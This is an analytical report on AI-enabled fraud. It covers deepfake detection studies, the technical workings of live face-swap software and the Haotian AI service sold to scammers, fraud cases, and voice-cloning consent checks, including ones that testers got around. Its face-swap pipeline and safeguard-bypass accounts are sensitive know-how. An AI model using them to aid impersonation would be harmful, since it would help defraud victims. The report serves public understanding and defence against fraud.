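Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, ran a much larger experiment with 973 American adults. Each person watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants averaged 62.5% accuracy. Their average confidence was close to that, at 64%, but they placed themselves around the 63rd percentile of the population. Those who were overconfident in their individual answers were more likely to think a video was real and more willing to share it with friends or family.

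Sound doesn't necessarily help people spot deepfakes. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested 110 people on clips with audio from two older collections of deepfakes. Participants were right 63.3% of the time on one collection and 59.5% on the other. After every answer, the website told them whether the video was real. When they judged the same videos again, their accuracy rose only to about 68% on both collections. This casts doubt on the advice to study a few examples of deepfakes, although some participants had probably just forgotten individual clips.

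Viewers of an endorsement scam have to judge whether the person on screen is really the minister. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) describes an experiment closer to that task, in which participants decided whether a speaker was the person named. They got 80.8% of all answers right, better than in most of the other studies, but still accepted more than a quarter of the fakes.

All of these people knew they were taking a test, which probably made them more suspicious than someone looking at Facebook. On the other hand, a scam advertisement contains clues that the experiments removed. A viewer who sees nothing wrong with the prime minister's mouth may still wonder why he is promising to multiply her savings. The recognition rates therefore measure how realistic the pictures are, but are a poor guide to what share of viewers would send money.

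### Whether video still lags behind voice

Heiding told the Guardian in February 2026 that voice cloning was already excellent but video was not yet. In December 2025, a computer scientist who studies deepfakes had been more impressed by video, writing in Fortune (2025) that its realism had made "a significant leap" thanks to models that keep a face and its surroundings consistent from one frame to the next.

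Heiding's view now looks out of date for short silent clips. People recognised 52.6% of DF26's fake videos, while Barrington's listeners recognised 60.8% of cloned voices. The experiments used different people and materials, so this doesn't prove that video has overtaken voice, but there is no sign that video lags far behind voice.

Some of this had happened before he spoke. Wan 2.2 came out in July 2025 and Veo 3.1 in January 2026. Participants failed to recognise about two-thirds of Wan 2.2's image-based clips as fake, and just over half of Veo's. LTX 2.3, whose clips were the hardest to recognise, followed in March.

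He may still be right about longer videos with speech, where the mouth, gestures and voice must match. In 2023, listeners already rated VALL-E's clones almost as close to the speaker as real recordings. LongCat 1.6 scored 3.44 out of 5 for human likeness in November 2026, which is a different measure but leaves obvious room for improvement. The DF26 team muted its clips, so its results can't show how convincing the newest models' videos are when they include speech.

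## How faces are swapped on live video calls

In a live face swap, an impostor sits in front of a camera while software replaces their face in every frame before the video reaches the other person on the call. The impostor can therefore answer questions live, such as when an accountant asks her supposed finance director why a payment is so urgent.

### From the operator's face to the call

*Transnational Organized Crime and the Convergence of Cyber-Enabled Fraud, Underground Banking* (2024), a report by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, describes face-swap software that sellers advertise to criminal groups on Telegram. The software first uses YOLOv5, a fast object detector, to find the face in each frame, and Google's FaceMesh to map landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It then aligns the face to a standard position so that the next stage always receives a picture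 with the same layout.

The software can take the target's identity from a single photograph. In a typical modern design, a face-recognition network turns the photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers like the one that describes a speaker in voice cloning. The numbers should barely change when the person smiles or frowns, so they describe identity rather than expression. The software can calculate them once, before the call.

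Another network, the generator, then produces the new face:

*y* = G(*x*, *e*)

Here *x* is the operator's face in the current frame, *e* is the target's embedding, and *y* is the result. The generator takes expression, head position and lighting from *x* and identity from *e*, so if the operator raises an eyebrow, the target's face does too.

Developers usually train such a generator by penalising several errors at once. A recognition network compares *y* with the target, using the same cosine formula used for voices. When the operator and the target are the same person, any difference between the output and the input is penalised, which trains the generator to preserve expressions. Another network penalises faces that look artificial.

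The software still has to put the new face back into the frame. For each pixel, it mixes the generated picture with the original one:

finished pixel = *m* × generated pixel + (1 − *m*) × original pixel

The value of *m* is 1 in the middle of the face and 0 outside it. Near the border it falls gradually from 1 to 0, which avoids a visible seam. The software then passes the finished picture to Zoom or WhatsApp as if it came from a webcam.

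Older programs often had to be trained separately on each new face. A single deepfake video could require several days of training, according to Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI*, an undated post on a fraud analyst's website. A generator that works from an embedding has already learned how faces look in general and needs only a photograph of the target.

### Why speed limits quality

At 25 frames per second, the software has to finish a frame every 40 milliseconds. The lip-sync program LatentSync takes about 310 milliseconds per frame on an H100 processor, nearly eight times as long. A live program therefore needs a faster method that can run on the operator's own computer.

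Face-swapping software can save time by generating a small face and enlarging it. Doubling the width and height of a picture quadruples the number of pixels, so a small face takes much less computation to produce, but it looks soft when it fills the screen. Compression on a video call can hide some of this, because real faces also look soft on a bad connection.

During a live call, face-swapping software can also use only the current and earlier frames, and the other person sees any mistakes as they happen. Someone editing a recorded video can smooth a flicker using the frames before and after it, or discard the take and record another.

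The sound also has to stay in sync with the picture. At 25 frames per second, viewers can notice a delay of one to three frames between them. If the operator also uses voice conversion, the voice and video programs have different delays, so someone has to delay the faster one to match. Even when the sound and picture are synchronised, the call becomes awkward if every answer arrives late.

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), an analysis of deepfake attacks on identity checks, mentions FastSwap, a lightweight research system that has demonstrated high-resolution face swaps in real time. Fast swaps therefore no longer have to sacrifice as much quality, although programs that take more time can still produce better results.

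### Hands, edges and the rest of the head

When a hand covers part of the face, the software has to estimate where the hidden landmarks are, which can make the new face jump or stretch. It also has to identify which pixels belong to the hand. If *m* stays at 1 across the whole face, the software draws the target's nose over the operator's fingers. A better program detects the hand and sets *m* to 0 there, so the real fingers stay visible.

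The edges of a swapped face are difficult to blend because the generated skin has to meet the operator's real forehead, jaw and neck, which may differ in colour or lighting. If the operator turns sideways or someone switches on a lamp, the border may briefly show. The World Economic Forum lists mismatched shadows, visible seams and flicker among the common faults, and found that compression can make seams more obvious. Compression can also help a fraudster by hiding a lack of sharp detail in the face.

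Police in Hong Kong therefore advised people to ask a caller to wave a hand in front of the face, according to Frank on Fraud. This was sensible when most programs handled hands badly, but software developers also knew about the test. The company Haotian AI soon advertised that its customers could cover or pinch their faces "without any flaws".

Most face swaps also leave the operator's hair, ears, neck and build unchanged. *“崩老头”屹立在AI 风口之上* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, points out that a fraudster impersonating a particular executive may need an operator with a roughly similar head. It adds that more advanced models can animate a whole person from a photograph during a call, with no operator on camera, but it names no such product and no fraud that used one.

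### Haotian AI

Haotian AI is the best-documented live face-swap tool marketed to scammers. An advertisement quoted by Frank on Fraud offers the software as a fix for chats that lack trust, with the line "After all, how could such a beautiful girl lie, right?" The tool works with WhatsApp, Microsoft Teams, Zoom and several other platforms. Huxiu reports that the company is based in Cambodia.

WIRED investigated the company in December 2025, reported prices of up to $4,980 a year, and traced at least $3.9 million in payments. The company denied that it served scammers. That denial is hard to reconcile with the advertisement, or with the fact that Frank on Fraud found the company's messages in Telegram channels that cater to people who run romance and investment scams. Some customers may only want to look better on a livestream.

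Joseph Cox, the reporter who had earlier fooled Lloyds Bank's voice check, tested the software for the news site 404 Media in May 2026, after weeks of contact with the sellers. According to Huxiu's retelling, a technician appeared on a video call as a Hong Kong star, and the swapped face stayed intact when he covered his mouth and eyes with his hand and touched his chin. A little later he appeared as a woman.

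Cox then sent a selfie, and the sellers had his face ready the same day. In 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, he describes a Teams call with a man who normally looked nothing like him. The man was using a gaming laptop, and on the call he had Cox's face, including the stubble and the bags under the eyes. The fake face stayed intact when the man put a hand over his nose, squeezed a cheek and touched his chin.

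This is much better evidence than an advertisement, because an independent reporter chose the face and saw the result on an ordinary calling program. But it is still a demonstration by or for one person, who knew the face was fake. Huxiu's account suggests that the sellers' own staff were on the other end of the call, and if so, they would have known which gestures the software could handle.

Face-swapping software can't handle every hand gesture. Huxiu reports that when an operator spreads the fingers in front of the face, the features may deform and an eyeball may suddenly bulge. Narrow strips of face show between the spread fingers, so the software has to separate many more edges than it does for a closed hand. A victim who asks for the right gesture might catch the fraud, but a face that stays undistorted no longer shows that the caller is genuine.

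Detection software may not catch the swap either. Huxiu reports that Xception, a neural network used to detect deepfakes, classified nearly all samples from the model as real, although it is normally right 89.1% of the time. Huxiu doesn't say who ran the test or how many samples it included. Detectors often do badly on fakes unlike those in their training data, so the result may be due as much to Xception's age as to the quality of the swap.

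The 404 Media investigation, excerpted in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, concluded that Haotian AI was probably based on open-source face-swap tools and that its real value lay in "sophisticated technical support". Huxiu reports that security researchers who took the software apart also found many open-source components.

Haotian AI sells a service that gets those components working together. Its staff can install the software remotely or, in parts of Cambodia, visit the customer's home or office. They update it as better models appear. Frank on Fraud found advertisements for one-button operation and "God Level Assistance", along with a claim of hundreds of programmers that nobody seems to have verified.

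The reported prices vary a good deal:

| Source | Price |
|---|---|
| Frank on Fraud, undated | $1,200 to $9,900 |
| WIRED, December 2025 | Up to $4,980 a year |
| Huxiu, September 2026 | $1,998 a year, plus $498 for a custom face |

The company may have cut its prices, or the figures may describe different packages. Huxiu adds that customers need at least an RTX 4080, a high-end gaming graphics card. Software to impersonate a particular person would cost $2,496 for the first year, about 40 times as much as a year's subscription to a voice-cloning service at $5 a month. The customer might also have to buy a computer.

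404 Media put the company's takings at more than $4 million. Huxiu equates this to nearly 2,000 purchases, which is $4 million divided by $1,998. At the top price WIRED reported, it would be about 800. The number of customers would be lower still if some renewed for a second year, but the number of users could be higher, because several operators in a large scam operation may share one copy. Nobody outside the company seems to know how many people use the software.

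Huxiu's headline also presents the $4 million as annual revenue, but according to the article the money came in from October 2023 onwards. If the total runs to May 2026, the average is about $1.5 million a year. That is a healthy income for a small software business, but it doesn't suggest that all fraudsters use the software.

### How many such tools exist

The World Economic Forum analyzed 17 face-swapping tools that its researchers collected from darknet forums, Telegram and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Most were built for entertainment or creative work, and few offered everything an impostor on a live call would want.

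| Feature | Tools out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Genuine real-time face swapping | 5 |
| Real-time swapping that can feed another program as a camera | 3 |
| Detailed preservation of expressions | 6 |
| Improved blending or handling of poor light | 2 |
| Voice cloning | 0 |

Many other tools advertised a "real-time preview" but had to finish the video on a remote server, which made them too slow for continuous conversation. The two with better blending worked mainly on still or recorded material. Anyone who also wanted the target's voice would generally have needed a separate program.

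These numbers come from the tools' own websites and documentation, because the researchers did not test the products. Sellers have an incentive to exaggerate, so fewer than five tools may have worked in real time. The analysis also says the researchers "consistently observed" timing errors, which is hard to reconcile with a method that relied on reading documentation. The table is best treated as a survey of what developers offered by early 2025.

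The World Economic Forum looked at whether fraudsters could pass the automated identity checks that banks use to open accounts. Such a check may require random movements and measure how quickly the person responds. A finance officer who thinks she is talking to her boss does neither, so a program that fails a bank's check might still fool her on a video call.

By October 2024, UNODC had identified more than ten deepfake software providers that specifically targeted criminal groups involved in fraud in Southeast Asia. Some offered voice swapping and same-day on-site installation, so Haotian AI's emphasis on service wasn't unusual. UNODC's figure counts sellers, so if several had repackaged the same open-source programs, the number of distinct technologies would be smaller.

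UNODC also found that mentions of deepfakes on the Telegram marketplaces and forums it monitored rose by more than 600% between February and July 2024. The market was probably growing, but mentions include advertisements, which a seller can post hundreds of times, so the increase doesn't measure how many fraudsters had used the software on a call.

A footnote in the same report suggests that many hadn't. Criminal groups in the region still preferred to put real people, or "models", on camera for romance, investment and impersonation scams because the available live face-swap software had "significant inadequacies". UNODC expected developers to fix many of these problems soon. Cox's call, about a year and a half later, suggests that at least one company had largely done so.

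### Four calls

Reports of fake video calls often leave out whether the software altered the video during the call. A fraudster can play a recording into a meeting as easily as a live face-swapped feed, and the person watching may not notice the difference if the people on screen do most of the talking.

The clearest case of a live fake is the job candidate whom Jason Rebholz described to the Guardian. A recording would have been almost useless in an interview, where the candidate has to answer questions he hasn't seen. The image looked plainly fake to Rebholz, who noticed flaws around the edges of the man's body and face. But Rebholz works in security, and another employer might have blamed the webcam for those flaws.

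The same Guardian article mentions a finance officer at a multinational company in Singapore who paid out nearly $500,000 in 2025 during what he believed was a video call with the company's leadership. It doesn't report whether the people on screen answered him. The fraudsters could have made the whole video in advance if he mostly listened, but they would almost certainly have needed a live system to answer unexpected questions.

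In the $25 million Arup fraud of early 2024, other colleagues on the Hong Kong employee's call were fake too. *Deepfake-as-a-Service* (2025), a report by the security company TEHTRIS, says of what appears to be this case that the employee "was speaking to an AI-generated imitation", which implies a conversation. But Baron Chan, a senior Hong Kong police officer, told the broadcaster RTHK at the time that he believed the fraudster had downloaded videos beforehand and used AI to add fake voices.

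According to the police account, the Arup fraud, the most expensive of these, needed no live face swap. The fraudsters could have used the same methods as the makers of endorsement videos and made as many attempts as they liked. This fits UNODC's finding that live face-swapping software wasn't very good in 2024. The case is therefore strong evidence that a video meeting can make a false payment request believable, but only weak evidence that criminals could convincingly change their faces in real time.

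*Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a victim who received a WhatsApp invitation to a private meeting, supposedly from the secretary to Singapore's cabinet. On the Zoom call, he saw what appeared to be Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, President Tharman Shanmugaratnam, the minister Indranee Rajah and several foreign dignitaries discussing funding connected to the Strait of Hormuz. The fake Wong thanked him for attending. A fake lawyer then took over, and the victim lost S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million).

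Beltran doesn't say whether the meeting was live. A live meeting would probably have needed a separate operator for each person who spoke, all acting convincingly. A recording would have been much easier to make, since politicians appear in plenty of public footage and the victim had little reason to interrupt a president. The lawyer, who had to deal with the victim directly, may not have needed anyone else's face.

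### What a paid product does to the barrier

Haotian AI's customers need much less technical skill because the company's staff choose the model, connect it to a camera and work out why the picture freezes. 404 Media concluded that "even the least tech-savvy criminals" could now use live deepfakes, which seems right for the software itself. Little source material is needed either, since one selfie was enough to copy Cox.

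An operator posing as a chief financial officer still has to speak the right language, know colleagues' names and react sensibly when the accountant mentions last month's audit. The software copies the operator's expressions, so if the operator looks nervous, the fake officer does too. A voice unlike the real officer's would also give the fraud away, unless the victim has never heard the officer speak.

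A payment of $499,000 would cover the first-year price of Haotian AI with a custom face about 200 times, so an established gang can treat the licence as a minor business expense. It can also use the same computer, operator and software for many attempts. Atherton's description of an industry fits this market because specialist companies now sell fraudsters both a tool and the labour to maintain it.

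Mylius's phrase "effectively no barrier to entry" fits live face-swapping less well. People with enough technical skill may be able to assemble something similar from free components, and people with enough money can hire Haotian AI to do it. But a beginner who can afford $5 for a cloned voice may not have $2,500 and a gaming computer before getting any money from a victim.

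## What checks the tool makers apply

Haotian AI markets its software to scammers, so requiring its permission does little to stop them. Companies such as ElevenLabs forbid fraud. To clone a voice, a customer has to open an account and upload a recording, and the company could refuse at either step. But several well-known services have let people copy a stranger's voice after ticking a box.

### Proving that the speaker agreed

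Customers tick a box to declare that they have the right to copy the voice. Honest customers learn the rules this way, and the declaration may help the company in a lawsuit, but a fraudster can also tick the box.

A spoken consent phrase is harder to fake. The service shows a sentence for the speaker to read aloud. Speech recognition then checks the words against the sentence, and speaker verification checks the voice against the sample. Both checks are needed because a matching voice alone doesn't show consent, and someone other than the voice's owner could read the sentence.

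Consent checks don't stop scams that can work without a particular person's voice. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) published letters in which Senator Maggie Hassan raised this problem with four companies. ElevenLabs' library of ready-made voices included "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices", which a romance scammer could use without cloning anybody.

### Consumer Reports' test of six products

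The best-known test of these checks is *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, published in March 2025. Its researchers chose companies that offered free or cheap cloning and varied in their safeguards. Brookman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman* that the researchers then tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. They succeeded easily with four of the six companies.

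| Product | Evidence of consent | Account details | Price of a custom clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick-box or similar declaration | More than a name and email | $5 |
| Speechify | Tick-box or similar declaration | Name, email or both | Free |
| PlayHT | Tick-box or similar declaration | Name, email or both | Free |
| Lovo | Tick-box or similar declaration | Name, email or both | Free |
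| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Name, email or both | Free |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | More than a name and email | $1 |

The prices come from NBC Miami, whose account is harsher than Brookman's. Brookman said Descript and Resemble AI both made misuse harder by asking for a specific phrase. NBC reported that Resemble AI asked for a live recording, which the researchers easily got past, leaving Descript as the only company with a "somewhat effective" safeguard. News stories therefore differ on whether four or five of the six products failed.

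Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo had the weakest checks, because a customer could clone a stranger's voice without paying or proving that the stranger had consented. Descript had the best consent check but asked for very little information about the customer. ElevenLabs asked for more information about the customer but had a weaker consent check. Its five-dollar fee won't deter a fraudster, but the payment leaves a record that investigators can follow, although the name on it may not be the fraudster's.

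Consumer Reports questioned the companies in November 2024, and several defended their practices, according to Claburn in The Register. ElevenLabs said it screened customers, used a "voice CAPTCHA", and blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures. It also said it was adding signed metadata to its audio, as Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reported. Resemble AI told NBC that it had "robust safeguards" against deepfakes and impersonation.

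Four of the six companies would have had little more than a name or an email address to help them catch a customer who used a clone for fraud. The researchers tested only whether they could make a clone, so the results don't show how often a company would have caught such a customer.

### What has changed since

PlayHT, one of the four weakest products, closed in December 2025, according to *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*, a marketing page from its competitor ElevenLabs. *Meta Acquires AI Startup That Generates Human-Sounding Voices* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Meta had bought the company behind PlayHT that July.

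Speechify has added a step that looks like a consent phrase. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general that the step is ineffective. Its *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by UCLA law students, alleges that Speechify asks the customer to have a script read aloud but never checks that the recording matches it. Speechify still uses the tick-box, and customers can still open an account with only an email address.

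The students cloned the voices of one private person and one public figure, Joe Biden. They had the Biden clone repeat the message from the 2024 New Hampshire robocalls. They also submitted scripts from known scams, including a fake tax demand and a grandchild's plea for bail money, and Speechify's voices read all of them. The complaint argues for one side, but it links to the Biden recording, so the evidence for that test doesn't rest only on the students' word.

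Speechify no longer offers voice cloning for free. The complaint lists the cheapest plan with cloning at $19 a month and alleges that the company charges for a full year at once, which would be $228. That is much more than ElevenLabs' $5, but the students describe Speechify's paywalls as easy to get around.

Brookman recommended filters that block phrases common in fraud, which might have stopped the students' scripts. They would be much less useful against the kidnapping scam in California, where the scammers used the daughter's cloned voice only to say that she loved her mother and was scared. People might also have legitimate reasons to request the same kinds of speech, such as a screenwriter who needs that line or a bank that wants a fake tax demand to train its staff.

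In April 2026 Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and the video-editing company VEED for figures, including how many people they had caught cloning voices without consent and how many of those they had caught before the clone was made. ElevenLabs gave Axios a general statement about its "comprehensive set of safeguards", and the other three did not immediately respond (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026). Without such figures, outsiders can find gaps by testing the products but can't tell how much fraud the checks prevent.

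Neither Consumer Reports' assessment nor the Speechify complaint included a test of whether a video generator would accept a photograph of a finance minister. The case of the student Olga Loiek is discouraging, because scammers apparently copied her with a HeyGen tool despite whatever checks HeyGen had at the time.

### How ElevenLabs changed its rules

ElevenLabs had to deal with misuse almost as soon as it opened its beta version to the public. In January 2023, users of the forum 4chan made celebrities' voices say racist and violent things. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 508* includes a report that in one clip, a copy of Emma Watson's voice read *Mein Kampf*.

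ElevenLabs responded that it could already trace any audio to the user who had generated it, and it asked the public about three further safeguards (AI Incident Database, *Tweet*, 2023). It could ask for payment details or full identification, have customers read a prompted text, or withdraw the cloning tool and approve each request by hand.

Two years later, Consumer Reports' researchers paid $5 and ticked a box to clone a voice with ElevenLabs. The company had therefore adopted a form of the first idea for its cheap cloning product, but not the other two. According to its safety page, it applies "technological verification" to its more advanced product, Professional Voice Cloning. But a scammer who needs a few seconds of a frightened voice may find the cheaper product good enough.

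In response to the Biden robocalls of January 2024, ElevenLabs banned the account responsible and tightened its policy on impersonating public figures the next month, GZERO Media reported. It introduced a list of "no-go voices", but 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* described tests in which the service still produced a clone of Biden's voice. ElevenLabs may have fixed that weakness since.

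A service can enforce a list like this with the same embeddings that researchers use to score clones. It compares each uploaded voice with the stored voices of protected people and refuses the upload if any similarity score exceeds a threshold. A low threshold catches more poor recordings of Biden but also turns away more customers who merely sound like him. If each comparison wrongly finds a match with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of refusing an innocent customer is

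1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of people on the list. Suppose *p* is one in 10,000. A list of 500 people would then block about 5% of innocent customers, and a list of 50,000 would block more than 99%. A service can therefore protect celebrities this way, but it can't protect everybody without a far more accurate test.

The block should make it harder to imitate Elon Musk, who appears in several of the scams Atherton cites. But a list of a few hundred names may well leave out Guernsey's chief minister and a Swedish financial journalist, who are also among his examples, and it would certainly leave out the cousin of the play-school owner in Indore.

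ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), last updated on 9 October, treats even a failed attempt to break the rules as a violation. It also covers people who use the technology through another company's app. ElevenLabs may suspend or ban offenders, who can appeal, and it has a form for anyone who believes someone has used their voice without consent. The company may pass information to the police when the law requires it or when it sees a serious risk of harm offline. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, ElevenLabs uses both AI classifiers and human reviewers to look for violations.

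Most of these measures take effect after the customer has the audio. The company can close an account and help identify its owner, but that won't recover money a family has already wired.

### Marking the output

A watermark is a faint pattern that software adds to a recording. In a simple design, the marked sound is

*y* = *x* + *αw*

Here *x* is the original sound, *w* is a secret pattern and *α* is its strength. Someone who knows *w* can measure how closely a recording correlates with it. A stronger pattern survives compression better but is easier to hear.

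Short clips are the hardest to check for a watermark. As a clip gets longer, the watermark's signal grows in proportion to the length, while random noise grows only with the square root, so the watermark stands out twice as clearly in a clip four times as long. A mother who gets a call with two frightened sentences in her daughter's cloned voice has no detector. Even if she had one, the watermark would be hard to detect in such a short clip, especially after the phone line had removed some of the sound.

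Content Credentials are signed information about a file's origin, in a format called C2PA. The maker's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and whether anyone has altered it since. But a file that has lost its credentials looks like the many genuine recordings that never had them, and ordinary phone calls don't carry them.

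Both kinds of mark help more against endorsement advertisements than against phone scams, because a social network receives the advertisement's file and could check it automatically before showing it to anyone. The check would work only if the tool used to make the advertisement adds marks.

### Why the checks don't bind open-weight models

None of these checks applies to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The model's licence may forbid fraud, but to enforce it the developer would have to find out who had broken it. The developer can include a watermark, but a user who controls the software may be able to leave it out.

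A fraudster can also choose the easiest of all the tools that are good enough. The barrier from permission is therefore roughly

barrier = min(*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ, *o*)

where each *h* is the money and effort needed to get a clone from one hosted service, including its checks, and *o* is what it takes to run an open-weight model. A stricter check at Descript makes no difference to a fraudster who can use Speechify instead. If every hosted service became strict, the barrier would rise to *o* and stop there.

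*o* is already small for someone with technical skills, because ZONOS3-Mini is free and runs on a laptop. It may be falling for others too. Hassan's letters cite September 2025 research by the security company NCC Group, which found that people with limited money and skill could get what they needed for real-time voice cloning. The checks probably matter most for an impulsive beginner who would give up if the first few websites refused.

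Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, acknowledged to Claburn that open-source software complicates matters but thought it was still worth pressing American companies to do better.

Claburn reports that Microsoft did not release VALL-E 2 because of the risk of impersonation and that OpenAI limited access to its Voice Engine. By January 2026 anyone could download the voice-cloning model Qwen3-TTS, so the two companies' restrictions at most delayed public access to this kind of tool.

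### The case for open release and easy access

The closure of PlayHT shows one advantage of open-weight models. According to ElevenLabs, PlayHT's customers lost their voice clones and had no direct way to move them elsewhere. Losing a clone would be a nuisance for a podcaster but far worse for someone who used it to speak. With a downloaded model, that person could keep using the voice after the developer went out of business, without a subscription or sending private recordings to a company.

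Researchers can also use open models to produce as many fakes as they need for training detectors. Closed companies can share their output too, which weakens this argument for open models. Reality Defender, which makes detection software, got more than 295 hours of synthetic speech through a partnership with ElevenLabs, Biometric Update reported.

The case for easy access also applies to tools without open weights. Steve Grobman, McAfee's chief technology officer, said in Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) that cloning could give a voice to people who cannot speak and help others communicate across languages. Brookman, who wants much stricter safeguards, also mentioned film dubbing, narration and audio editing. Cliff Weitzman started Speechify to help with his own dyslexia, according to the Consumer Federation of America's complaint.

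Strict consent checks can hinder the people with the strongest claim to voice cloning. Someone who has already lost their speech can't read a consent phrase aloud, and may have only old recordings of their voice. A company could review these requests by hand, though that takes time and money. A tick-box gives such a person immediate access, but it also gives access to anyone else who ticks it.

### What the law requires of makers

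Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to add machine-readable marks to what their systems produce, so that others can detect AI-generated or altered content. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives the start dates as 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for those already on the market, so the duty now covers both. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

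A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Its signatories combine digitally signed metadata with imperceptible watermarks, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Audio and video already circulating before 2 August don't need marks, according to another law firm, Cobalt.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers transparency, so a company could correctly mark every file as AI-generated and still let its customers clone strangers' voices and faces. The Act also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but fraudsters will presumably ignore that requirement.

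American regulators rely more on general consumer law. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and Gedye told Claburn there was "a good argument" that some cloning products violate it. The Consumer Federation of America makes that argument in detail in a complaint against Speechify, though its claims are not rulings. It argues that the lack of identity checks is unfair because victims suffer substantial harm they can't reasonably avoid. It calls the script-reading step deceptive because it only looks like a protection. It also argues that Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, doesn't protect a company whose own software generates the speech.

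Other federal rules target the impersonator or the caller. In 2024 the FTC finalised a ban on impersonating governments and businesses and proposed extending it to individuals. The extension was still not final in March 2025, when Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) called for it. The Federal Communications Commission has outlawed AI-generated voices in scam robocalls, but that ban doesn't require voice-cloning companies to check for consent.

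Some states have gone further. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects people against unauthorised copies of their voices, and the complaint accuses Speechify of breaking that law and digital forgery laws in Pennsylvania and Washington. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, points to California laws that require content disclosures. Several bills on deepfakes and impersonation were pending in Congress in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*.

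## What a scam needs besides a convincing fake

Since about 2020, fraudsters have run investment scams under the name Quantum AI, supposedly a trading platform that makes easy profits with artificial intelligence. Fake videos have shown Elon Musk, Martin Lewis and Keir Starmer recommending it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1236* (2025) gathers 28 reports on this and related schemes. They describe copied news sites, phishing pages and phone calls as well as deepfakes, so the fraudsters had a good deal to arrange besides the videos.

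Nobody seems to know whether one group is behind Quantum AI. The record lists most of the people running the scams as unknown, and the name may be a brand that unrelated gangs share. In November 2025 Atherton was planning to make this record a "central node" for the scattered reports, but some cases still have their own IDs. Atherton's August 2026 list includes one of these cases, a deepfake of Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin.

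A scam of this type usually has six stages:

| Stage | What the fraudster needs | Where AI can help |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | An advertiser account and money for ads | Fake videos; many versions of the text and pictures |
| Hiding the scam page | Web domains and routing software | Harmless-looking decoy pages |
| False news site | A copy of a real outlet's design and a contact form | Articles, pictures and translation |
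| Call or chat | Salespeople, phone numbers and messaging accounts | Translation, suggested replies and some automated chats |
| Fake trading account | A website that displays invented profits | Mostly as a selling point, such as "AI trading" |
| Payment and laundering | Bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets, and people to move the money | No clear role in the cases below |

### Buying the advertisements

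Jeff Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, tried the first stage in November 2025. His account is in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, along with the rest of a prizewinning series on Meta. His ads showed money raining down on a man at a computer and asked whether viewers wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He told the agencies that sold him access to advertiser accounts that he meant to break Meta's rules, and they took his business anyway. Each charged $30 or less to set up an account, plus a commission.

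The ads reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. More than three dozen got in touch, including a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work. Horwitz told them that he was a reporter and that the returns were too good to be true.

One can write the takings from such a campaign as

takings = people reached × share who make contact × share of those who pay × average payment

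Horwitz's test gives rough values for the first two terms, 20,000 and 0.2%. He had planned to spend about $300 on the ads, or roughly $8 per enquiry. If two of the people who enquired had each paid $250, as one Canadian victim did at first, their payments would have covered the cost of the ads.

Horwitz's ads didn't contain a deepfake. A famous face would probably have persuaded more people to make contact, but the share who then pay depends mainly on what happens after the click, and Horwitz stopped at the click. Meta's advertising system also offered to make ten more versions of his ads with AI. Some showed invented people, and one read, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He declined the offer, but a fraudster could get many variations this way without buying a separate tool.

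An earlier story by Horwitz, the main basis of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1268*, reported how much Meta earned from such ads. According to internal documents, the company projected in late 2024 that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, a category that includes illegal casinos and banned medical products. According to another document, ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, and Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion of these ads a day. Neither revenue figure separates deepfakes from other ads.

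Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% probability of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices to discourage them.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's approach. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said the company later found the true figure was lower, though he wouldn't give it. He also said Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025 and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. He said the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had shown a decline in scam reports.

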